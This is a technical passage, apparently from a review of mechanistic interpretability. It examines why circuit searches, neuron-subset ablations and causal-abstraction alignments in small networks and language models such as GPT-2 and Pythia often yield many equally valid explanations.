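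The researchers also trained 100 networks on data in which some of the four inputs were more common than others. Networks trained on more uneven data had more circuits, but the number of algorithms and mappings did not change significantly. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the fitted line predicts a negative number of circuits for perfectly even data, which has 2 bits of entropy. The line has an intercept of 556 circuits and falls by 326 for each bit.

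Méloux and colleagues conclude on a conference poster that the problem does not disappear with larger networks or different training. The experiments support this for the network sizes and training setups they covered.

### Nested and near-duplicate explanations

Many of the counted explanations hardly differ. For example, adding a connection with a weight close to zero to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Ten such connections would turn one circuit into 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The paper doesn't report how many of the 85 circuits contain one another. However, it reports that preferring the sparsest explanation still left more than one, which suggests that nesting doesn't account for all of them.

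The paper's appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, and these overlap a good deal. The circuit has two neurons in its second hidden layer, which we can call P and Q. Two of the interpretations give them the same bits:

| A, B | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In one interpretation the output is NOT P, and in the other it is Q AND NOT P. Méloux and colleagues count these as different explanations because their formulas differ. But the two formulas give different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens with the four inputs.

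If we merge all the interpretations that give every neuron the same bit on every input, the 24 become six. These six differ only in their cut-offs. For instance, one neuron in the first hidden layer is a NAND gate (NOT of AND) with a cut-off of −0.003 and a NOR gate (NOT of OR) with a cut-off of 0.321. Its activation falls as more inputs turn on, whereas in the A + B example the activation rises.

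An intervention could distinguish NOT P from Q AND NOT P. The researcher would set P to its value when A = 0 and B = 1, and Q to its value when both inputs are 1. P and Q would then both be 0, so the output should be 1 under NOT P and 0 under Q AND NOT P. The interpretation search doesn't run such tests and uses only the activations that ordinary inputs produce. Its queries are therefore observational, and much of the ambiguity is the same kind of underspecification that affects probes.

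The what-then-where strategy does use interventions, and it found far fewer explanations of the same network. It found 12 minimal mappings, for four of the 56 formulas, while the circuit search found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations in all. The counts of mappings and interpretations aren't directly comparable, because the interpretation search allowed more kinds of gate and counted every circuit separately.

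Even the 12 mappings contain duplicates. Two of the four formulas are

- NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B)
- NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

By De Morgan's laws, these are the same formula with some gates negated, and their mappings use the same neurons. The other two formulas form a similar pair. Méloux and colleagues say their main experiments leave out trivial variations such as negated gates, but this list includes them. Merging these variations leaves six mappings. The remaining pair also adds little, since it computes XOR and then combines it with A OR B, which doesn't change the result.

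The six mappings therefore describe nearly the same algorithm and differ mainly in which neurons they assign to it. Either of two neurons in the first layer can stand for A OR B, and in the longer formula either of two neurons in the second layer can stand for XOR. This looks more like overdetermination than a difference in the algorithm. In the XOR network with 159 mappings, the mappings differ more seriously, because "at least one input is on" and "only A is on" are different variables, and no relabelling of 0 and 1 turns one into the other.

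The number of explanations thus depends on when two of them count as the same. For example, the paper's diagram of the XOR experiment gives 25 unique abstractions, while its text gives 45,543 interpretations. Sun and Toneva (2026) say in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that there is no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They study the related problem of determining whether two different models share an interpretation.

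### Explanations that the searches leave out

The counts are also too low, for two reasons. In the experiments on larger networks, Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the network, because there were too many others to enumerate. The excluded circuits are the largest and probably have the most interpretations each. The interpretation search also assigns a gate to each neuron but never to a group. Methods for language models often look for variables spread over many units, so the search excludes a kind of explanation that researchers take seriously.

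The searches consider only logic gates, but a network can also compute XOR by arithmetic. Suppose that one neuron computes h₁ = A + B, another computes h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1), and the output is

Y = h₁ − 2h₂

This network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are on. Reading h₁ as an OR gate ignores the difference between h₁ = 1 and h₁ = 2, but the network's output depends on that difference. If h₁ were 1 instead of 2 when h₂ = 1, Y would be −1 instead of 0.

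Allowing arithmetic explanations would increase the total, but requiring explanations to predict the activations themselves, and not just which side of a cut-off they fall on, would rule out most of the gate readings. The count of 45,543 interpretations therefore depends on a particular set of admissible explanations E and a lenient measure of error D. Méloux and colleagues chose Boolean circuits because they can express any computation and so are enough to show that the criteria allow several answers. That is a good reason for using them to find counterexamples, but it doesn't make the number of counterexamples meaningful in itself.

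The number of perfect circuits also depends on how the search removes the rest of the network. The search deletes neurons outside the circuit, which is the same as setting them to 0. Setting them to another value might leave fewer perfect circuits, as in the earlier network with two copies of the input.

### When equivalent circuits arise

A 2026 workshop paper, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, looked for the conditions that produce several equivalent circuits. Its experiments also used small networks trained on Boolean tasks, varying in architecture and training method. Wider hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as an L1 penalty, were only weakly correlated with uniqueness, so researchers can't rely on them to make a circuit unique.

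Task complexity strongly predicted the number of redundant circuits. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. We would expect this if many perfect circuits consist of the same pathway with different unneeded parts attached. The result also fits the finding that networks trained on several gates have fewer explanations. When circuits share a pathway, a researcher could report that pathway, even though no single circuit is the only correct one.

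### From logic gates to large models

Méloux and colleagues also trained a somewhat larger network, with layers of 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate the circuits of the whole network, so they split it at the first layer of three units, recorded the activations there, and searched the last part as if it were a separate network. That part contained 3,209 valid circuits.

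They argue that any valid circuit in the first part can be combined with each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. It must have at least 3,209, because the whole first part always reproduces its own output and is therefore a valid circuit. But these 3,209 circuits all share the first part and differ only in the last 21 of the network's 117,141 connections, a part about as small as the XOR networks. The experiment shows that non-uniqueness can occur with real images as inputs, but we can learn little from it about how non-uniqueness changes with scale.

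Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from large language models in architecture, data and task, and that the problem may not affect larger models. They argue that if it doesn't, someone would have to show why.

The numbers will probably be different for language models. An XOR circuit has to give the right answer for only four combinations of inputs, and there are only 16 possible functions of two bits. A language-model circuit has to match a probability distribution over tens of thousands of tokens on many prompts, which far fewer subgraphs will do by chance. But researchers accept language-model circuits that match the full model only approximately, which lets more candidates through. Language models also learn many more tasks than these small networks and are far wider. In the small networks, learning more tasks reduced the counts, while greater width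 increased them.

The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a perfect score on the usual criteria guarantees a unique explanation. It can't show how often the explanations of a large model conflict. Researchers can't enumerate all the circuits in a large model, but they can search for several that differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports circuits in language models that perform a task well but have little structure in common.

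## Which components do the work: circuits in language models

When several circuits in a language model perform the same task but share few edges, they could be separate mechanisms or variants of a single one.

### How researchers find and judge a circuit

Many circuit studies use indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The correct continuation of "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once, and GPT-2 Small nearly always predicts it.

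GPT-2 Small is a transformer with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and an MLP block (a small network that processes each word position separately). Every head and block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and all later components read from it. The computation graph therefore has an edge from each component to nearly every later one. Each head has separate incoming edges for its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine which words the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. Counted this way, the graph has about 32,500 edges.

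Researchers have several ways to choose the edges of a circuit. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, is a greedy search that works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to avoid running the model once per edge. If an edge carries the activation a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, and g is the score for the behaviour, the estimated effect of patching the edge is

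(a′ − a) · ∂g/∂a

The researcher keeps the edges with the largest estimates. The estimate is exact only if g changes at a constant rate between a and a′, so a common variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between them. Other methods learn a mask by giving every edge a switch and adjusting all the switches together with gradient descent, while the model's weights stay fixed.

Researchers usually want a circuit to be complete and sparse as well as faithful. A circuit is complete if the rest of the model fails without it, and sparse if it has few edges. For IOI, researchers often measure accuracy, the share of prompts on which "Mary" gets a higher probability than "John". Guessing scores 50 per cent. Accuracy is a much weaker test than matching the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

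### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which appeared at the conference ICML in 2026, reports a search for circuits that differ as much as possible. The researchers used DiscoGP, a method that learns a mask and sets every edge outside the circuit to zero. (They call a subgraph that works under this condition a sheaf.) Each edge e has an adjustable number l_e, and the logistic function σ turns it into a score between 0 and 1 for keeping the edge. Training minimises

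L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The first three terms penalise wrong answers from the circuit, a large number of edges, and a remainder that can still do the task. The last term is new. If R contains the edges of earlier circuits and E is the set of all edges, then

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges in R

Keeping an edge that an earlier circuit used therefore costs more than keeping a fresh one.

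On IOI, the search found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both answered every prompt correctly, and removing either from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46 per cent. They had 96 edges in common, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 edges in their union. The paper describes this as close to chance. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46 edges

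or 1.9 per cent of their union, so the real overlap is about twice what chance would give. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points had an overlap of 18.5 per cent, nearly ten times chance. On eight other benchmarks, covering English grammar and Python documentation, the penalty produced pairs with overlaps of 5 to 11 per cent and accuracies above 91 per cent.

The two IOI circuits differ much less in their components than in their edges. They share 64 per cent of the heads, blocks and other nodes that either uses. But each circuit includes about 70 per cent of all nodes, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 54 per cent.

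The drop to 46 per cent is hard to explain if the two circuits are independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit removes the 96 edges it shares with the second but leaves the second's other 1,193 edges in place. If the second circuit were a separate pathway that could do the task alone, like the second copy of the input in the two-pathway network, the model should still answer correctly. Either some of the shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the other edges left in the model interfere with the second one.

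### Twenty circuits and the edges they share

The researchers repeated the IOI search 20 times, with and without the penalty:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of edges | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.6% |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |

They take the small number of edges common to all the circuits as evidence that the circuits are not converging on a common core. However, this number can never rise as circuits are added. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all twenty, and together they would cover about 14,000 edges, roughly twice as many as the real circuits do. The circuits are therefore much more alike than random sets.

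The 11 edges found in all 20 circuits score over 90 per cent on their own. Most of the 900 or so other edges in each circuit therefore add little to its accuracy, and low overlap among them is weak evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms. Near-duplicates inflated the counts for small networks in the same way.

The researchers found that three of the 11 edges form a chain that scores 86.7 per cent. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and then to the output. The head's queries and keys receive no input, so they are the same at every position, and the head attends equally to every word instead of singling out a particular name. But Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one that lowers the score of the names it attends to. If it still does so here, it will lower the score of "John", which occurs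 twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. That would solve the task, but the full model may not solve it this way, because there the head can attend to some words more than others.

The researchers conclude that none of the three edges is indispensable, because removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher. Removing any two lowers it to about 31 per cent. This is puzzling because removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the break can't explain why removing a second does so much damage. An accuracy of 31 per cent is also well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually ranks the wrong name higher.

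The three edges do seem to be needed for IOI as a whole. When the researchers prohibited all three, the search found no circuit that was more than 80 per cent accurate. They then split the prompts by whether the repeated name or the other name comes first. For each half, they found accurate circuits without the three edges, because more circuits fit a narrower set of prompts.

A stricter measure of error, by contrast, makes circuits from different random starts more alike. Edge Pruning, another method that learns masks, normally tries to match the model's full probability distribution, and its circuits then overlapped by at least 34 per cent on IOI. When the circuits only had to produce the correct name, the lowest overlap fell to 6.4 per cent. Much of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from requiring the circuit to reproduce only a choice between two names.

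The researchers repeated the 20-circuit series on Pythia-160M. The circuits again had few edges in common, 50 without the penalty and 39 with it. But they were larger, averaging more than 2,200 edges, and only about 80 per cent accurate on IOI.

### The argument that many circuits must exist

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also offers a theorem to explain these results. The theorem assumes that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of edges, and if there are more circuits than distinguishable sums, at least two circuits must have nearly the same sum. Both give the model's answers if the full model prefers the right answer by a margin of γ and each circuit's logits stay within γ/2 of the model's.

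The result depends mostly on the proof's assumptions. The proof leaves out the model's normalisation layers and treats the effect of edges as linear, although a circuit leaves out about 97 per cent of them. It also assumes that removing edges changes the logits by less than half the margin, which is close to assuming that the circuits are faithful. Without this assumption, two circuits could agree and both be wrong.

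The theorem's formal statement also assumes that two suitable sets of edges with little overlap exist. A separate lemma derives their existence from a very demanding counting condition. The proof counts one edge per head or block, so GPT-2 Small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The proof's bound on the number of distinguishable sums is at least 2ⁿ for n prompts, so the condition fails for 156 or more prompts. The conclusion might still hold, because similar prompts make many of those sums impossible. But the theorem only describes how many circuits could arise, and does not show that GPT-2 has them.

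### Finding a mechanism or building one

Learning a mask is a kind of training. There are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ ways to choose 929 of 32,500 edges, and the search looks for one that gets a two-way choice right. The search may assemble a working circuit from parts that do something else in the full model. Zero ablation makes this more likely, because it puts the remaining components in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. The three-edge chain could be such a circuit. A test on new prompts would show whether the circuit follows a general rule, but not whether the full model follows that rule.

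The ablation method affects how much circuits vary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also reports runs of ACDC that differed only in the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. When removed edges carried activations from another prompt, 174 edges appeared in every run, about half of an average circuit. With zero ablation, the circuits were six times as large, and only about 14 per cent of an average circuit appeared in every run. However, zero ablation can't fully explain the variation, because the Edge Pruning circuits that overlapped by 6.4 per cent used activations from other prompts.

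The obvious control is to run the same search on GPT-2 with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did for SAEs. If it found accurate circuits there too, we could infer little from their accuracy about what the model learned in training. The paper's main experiments do not include this control, and none of its appendices is devoted to it. Until someone runs it, we can't tell how much of the result is due to the search.

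This objection is weaker for the smallest circuits. There are only about 6 × 10¹² ways to choose three edges, far too few for one of them to match hundreds of unrelated answers by chance. The chain must use something GPT-2 learned about names, even if the model normally uses it differently.

### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Jingcheng Niu, with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, reports a test of whether structurally different circuits do different things. The researchers used a copying task in which the model should produce D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. The words are random, so their meaning doesn't help. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, with four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five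 Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. They replaced the activations on removed edges with activations from corrupted prompts, and ACDC compared the full probability distributions.

The circuits differed, and common words seemed to have different circuits from rare ones. In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5 per cent on average, compared with 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models, ranging from 1 to 3 percentage points.

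Makou and colleagues tested whether these differences mattered by adding the edges found in only one condition to those found in all five. Specialised edges should help mainly with words from their own band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the benefit to other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the benefit to their own. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

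The edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to do the task. In all but the smallest model, they closed 99 per cent or more of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all conditions and the full circuits. The edges common to all conditions included most of a known copying mechanism. In this mechanism, some heads attend to the previous word, and others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. Edges specific to one band were mostly unstable, with about 90 per cent appearing in only one of three searches.

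To check that the method could detect different mechanisms, the researchers built a case where they knew the answer. They trained ten small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, with the first token of the prompt determining which rule applied. Six models learned both rules, and separate ablations confirmed that these models used different components for each. In these six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent, while circuits for different rules overlapped by only 21 per cent. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

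Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for the pattern in the copying task, where the circuits look specialised but do the same job. They repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, where 94 to 99 per cent of the benefit carried over to other bands of matched word length. They conclude that researchers should not assume a single discovered circuit uniquely identifies the mechanism.

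One of their supporting tests is weaker than it looks. They copied the activation at the final word position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, using the layer where this worked best. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94 per cent of the time. But in three of the five models that layer was the last one, where the activation already contains the answer, so the swap would probably have worked even if the bands had reached their answers by different routes.

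The study also does not show that the IOI circuits in GPT-2 share a mechanism. Its circuits overlapped far more than the 4.1 per cent of the penalised pair, and were found without a penalty on overlap. Makou and colleagues distinguish noise in the search, several minimal subgraphs for the same computation, and real redundancy in the model. They acknowledge that most of their results cannot separate the last two, which would require targeted ablation of several circuits. Still, both studies found a small shared set of edges that accounts for most of the performance, which is hidden when circuits are compared by their total overlap.

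The usual way of scoring circuits can also hide differences between them. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in a circuit, including edges that the search did not select. For the edges common to all conditions in the largest model, keeping these extra edges raised accuracy from about 12 to about 97 per cent. Such a score shows that the selected components are enough, but not that the selected edges are.

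### Self-repair and redundancy

Ablation can also mislead because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for the one removed. When Wang and colleagues ablated GPT-2's name mover heads, which normally copy the right name into the prediction in IOI, backup heads that had contributed little took over. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues described the same compensation between layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found it on ordinary text in models of various families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt, and it sometimes overcorrected.

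Some of this compensation comes from rescaling and needs no backup component. Before the final prediction, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the stream's size from 5 to 4, the rescaling makes everything else 5/4 as large as it would otherwise have been. The other heads then contribute more to the logits, although their behaviour hasn't changed. Rushing and Nanda identified this rescaling as one source of self-repair.

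Self-repair makes the effect of ablating a component smaller than the component's normal contribution. Suppose a head adds 3 to the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John", and backup heads add an extra 2 when it is removed. Ablating the head then lowers the difference by only 1. Both figures are correct, but 3 is the head's contribution in the unmodified model, while 1 is how much the model depends on it.

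A model can be redundant in normal operation, meaning that several pathways contribute before anyone intervenes. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Dutta and colleagues examined Llama-2 7B as it reasoned step by step. Several pathways wrote the answer to the residual stream at once, each drawing on a different part of the text. A researcher can distinguish redundant pathways from backup heads by measuring each component's contribution in the unmodified run, where backup heads contribute little.

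*All Circuits Lead to Rome* places its circuits in the second category and argues that they are all active during normal operation. But its main test runs each circuit with about 97 per cent of the model's edges set to zero. This is a much larger intervention than ablating a few heads, and it could activate backup heads. The test therefore shows that a circuit can do the task alone, but doesn't establish that it was contributing before the edges were set to zero.

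### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so a researcher can test them all, even in a language model. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, after a demonstration by the company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but it answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons. Yavuz used smaller models and different neurons to find out how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary.

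The first experiment tested the small model Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the margin on rephrased and new questions. One interpretation is that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

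However, replacing the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 from one question to another, so zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the rest of the model relied on. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about a particular capital. The two ablations gave different results because zeroing tests whether the model needs the neurons' usual activity, while replacement tests whether it needs their values for the specific question.

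The second experiment tested three models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each question had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (here, "Simba"). It never did so when Yavuz patched random neurons. This time, values from other questions were also disruptive. In another group of Qwen3-1.7B neurons, chosen by zero ablation, they reduced the margin by about as much as zeros did.

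Changing the answer never required the whole group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Such pairs don't have to be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so any subset with a large enough total effect could reverse the answer. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons will reverse the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The results fit this explanation. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data, so this comparison is exploratory.

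The groups transferred well to rephrasings of the same question, where the ranking of the 4,095 non-empty subsets stayed almost the same. On other questions, the median reduction was only 9 to 18 per cent of the margin, compared with 152 to 189 per cent on the question for which Yavuz had selected them. The experiments were small, with at most 11 questions per model and interventions only at the last word position. A subset that changes an answer is not a circuit in the earlier sense, because nobody has shown that it can produce the right answer alone.

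### Consistent components and specific neurons

If a circuit explains how a model does a task, it should be similar from one example to the next and different from the circuits for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included IOI, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to select the most important 10 per cent of units for each of 1,000 examples per task. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples. They ran this procedure first on whole heads and MLP blocks, and then on individual MLP neurons.

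| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component-level circuits are consistent but not specific. Ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task about as much as ablating an unrelated task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, which may do general work that any task requires. The neuron-level circuits are specific, but few of the neurons that are important in one example are important in most others. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

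There were exceptions. The components found only in the addition circuit did seem specific to addition, because ablating them removed 95 per cent of accuracy on that task and 25 per cent on the others. For IOI, ablating the neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged, so the circuit was not necessary for the task.

High consistency under one attribution method does not show that a task has a unique circuit, because another method may find a different one. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in EAP-IG with a different backward signal. The broad contrast between components and neurons remained, but the two methods identified different components. At the component level, the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 23 per cent, while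 the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 56 per cent.

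## Which algorithm a network runs: causal abstraction

A circuit shows which parts of a network can produce a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. Causal abstraction starts from a candidate algorithm. It can distinguish between algorithms that give the same output on every input, but only if researchers restrict how activations can represent the algorithm's variables.

### Intervening and translating

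Let τ be a function that translates the state of a network (all its activations) into the state of an algorithm (the values of all its variables), and let ω translate interventions on one into interventions on the other. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every input x and every intervention I under consideration,

τ(network on x after I) = algorithm on x after ω(I)

Causal abstraction requires that intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* presents this idea as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

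*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement does not determine where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, does determine this, because it divides the network's units into separate groups, one for each variable and one for unused units, and requires τ to compute each variable from its own group alone.

For example, suppose a network takes three bits and outputs 1 only if all three are 1. Its hidden layer contains h = a AND b and a copy of c, and its output is h AND c. There are two candidate algorithms:

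- the ab algorithm computes u = a AND b, then outputs u AND c;
- the bc algorithm computes v = b AND c, then outputs a AND v.

Both algorithms are correct on all eight inputs. To tell them apart, we run the network on the base input (1, 1, 1) but replace h with 0, its value on the source input (0, 1, 1). The network then outputs 0. Making the same swap for u in the ab algorithm also gives 0, because u is 0 on the source. Swapping v in the bc algorithm gives 1, because v is 1 on both inputs. The network's output therefore matches the ab algorithm's.

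Interchange-intervention accuracy repeats this test on many pairs of inputs. For n pairs of a base b_i and a source s_i,

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b_i ← s_i) = A(b_i ← s_i)]

Here N(b ← s) is the network's output on b after the swap from s, A(b ← s) is the algorithm's, and 1[…] is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. The eight inputs form 64 pairs. With h standing for u, the ab algorithm matches the network on all of them. With h standing for v, the bc algorithm matches it on 52, an IIA of 0.81. An IIA means little without a baseline, and here predicting 0 every time would score higher, at 0.875, because the network outputs 0 after 56 of the 64 swaps.

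No other choice of activations would make the bc algorithm fit the network. The inputs (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) both give h = 0 and c = 1, but v is 1 for one and 0 for the other, so v can't be computed from the hidden layer.

### Learning an alignment

In larger networks, variables rarely correspond to individual units, so researchers search for coordinates that do, usually with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced. The researcher chooses a layer and applies an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to its activations. The first k of the resulting coordinates stand for the variable. If h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and source inputs, a swap replaces the first k coordinates of φ(h_b) with those of φ(h_s), and φ⁻¹ turns the result back into activations.

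The search leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts φ by gradient descent, so that the output after each swap matches the algorithm's prediction. If y_i is that prediction, the loss is

−Σ log p(y_i | b_i ← s_i)

The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that the search has not used.

In the original version φ is a rotation. If k = 1, the swap exchanges only the part of the activations that lies along one direction, given by a unit vector w:

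h′ = h_b + (w·(h_s − h_b)) w

The map φ is trained to match the algorithm's predictions, so training might create the predicted behaviour instead of finding it in the network, as can happen with learned masks for circuits. A rotation has limited capacity to do this, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation, or even linear.

### An alignment for almost any algorithm

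Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, causal abstraction rules out almost nothing. Any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that swaps use only values that the network can reach from real inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
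- Every layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different activations.
- In every layer, and for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network prefer that output to all others.
- The network has enough units and layers to give each variable its own unit, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

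The bc algorithm failed because the three-bit network is not injective. Suppose we add copies of a and b to its hidden layer and the output ignores them. The network still computes the same output, but every input now has its own activations.

We can then align the network with either algorithm. We number the inputs from 0 to 7 by reading their bits in binary, so (0, 1, 1) is 3 and (1, 1, 1) is 7. To illustrate, we use two of φ's coordinates, which map the activations for input i to the pair (i, i). The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable. A swap from source 3 into base 7 gives the pair (3, 7). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations φ⁻¹ assigns to it. We can also read both inputs from the pair, so we can work out the algorithm's output and choose activations that make the network match it. These activations give 0 for the ab algorithm and 1 for the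 bc algorithm. Doing this for all 56 pairs of different inputs gives each algorithm an IIA of 1.

The general proof applies this construction layer by layer. The third assumption and the network's continuity guarantee uncountably many activations for each output. There are only countably many pairs to place, so there are always enough activations for φ to remain invertible.

The resulting φ⁻¹ contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so the algorithm is in the map. The network supplies little more than a record of the input and a way to produce each output. The theorem is also an extreme case of monotonicity, because when every invertible map is allowed, nearly every algorithm that solves the task is an exact explanation.

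The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights is almost surely injective, if we ignore rounding. They concede that the third assumption can fail in models with a large vocabulary, though earlier work suggests that it usually holds in practice. More importantly, the theorem does not show that anyone could learn φ from a limited number of swaps. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting.

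### Experiments with flexible alignment maps

To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can represent complicated functions and is easy to invert.

One experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The inputs determine three facts, p, q and r, each of which says whether two vectors are equal. The output is given by either of two equivalent formulas:

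- And-Or-And: (p AND q) OR (q AND r)
- And-Or: q AND (p OR r)

The researchers trained one small network to store the intermediate values of And-Or-And in its second layer, and another to store those of And-Or. They balanced the test pairs so that a swap should change the output in half of them. In the second layer, linear maps identified the right formula. The And-Or-And network had an IIA of about 1 for its own formula and 0.75 for the other, and the And-Or network had about 1 and 0.65. With the flexible maps, both formulas scored close to 1 in both networks. These scores came from held-out pairs, so memorising the training examples cannot explain them.

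Flexible maps can also hide where a variable is. In a related task, the network had to classify whether two equality tests give the same result. Linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than before it, which suggested that the variables were easiest to manipulate in the earlier layers. This difference disappeared with the flexible maps.

The researchers also tested Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on indirect object identification. Their algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other person's name. Random guessing would again score 50 per cent. With flexible maps, IIA was close to 100 per cent for randomly initialised models of every size. The trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, yet the researchers could still align the algorithm with them,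 although less accurately.

These models violate the assumption that the network solves the task. That assumption matters for runs without a swap, where φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out and leave the network's output unchanged. But every test in this experiment included a swap, which probably let the map produce the right answer itself.

IIA depended heavily on the complexity of the map. The model with 410 million parameters began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Linear maps came close to this only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This suggests that linear maps measure something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself,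 so they may have learned part of the task too.

In the main experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. The result was clearer when the two sets had no names in common. The researchers then found no successful alignment for the untrained model, even with complex maps. For the trained model, the flexible map still had a perfect IIA, and the linear map had a fairly high one.

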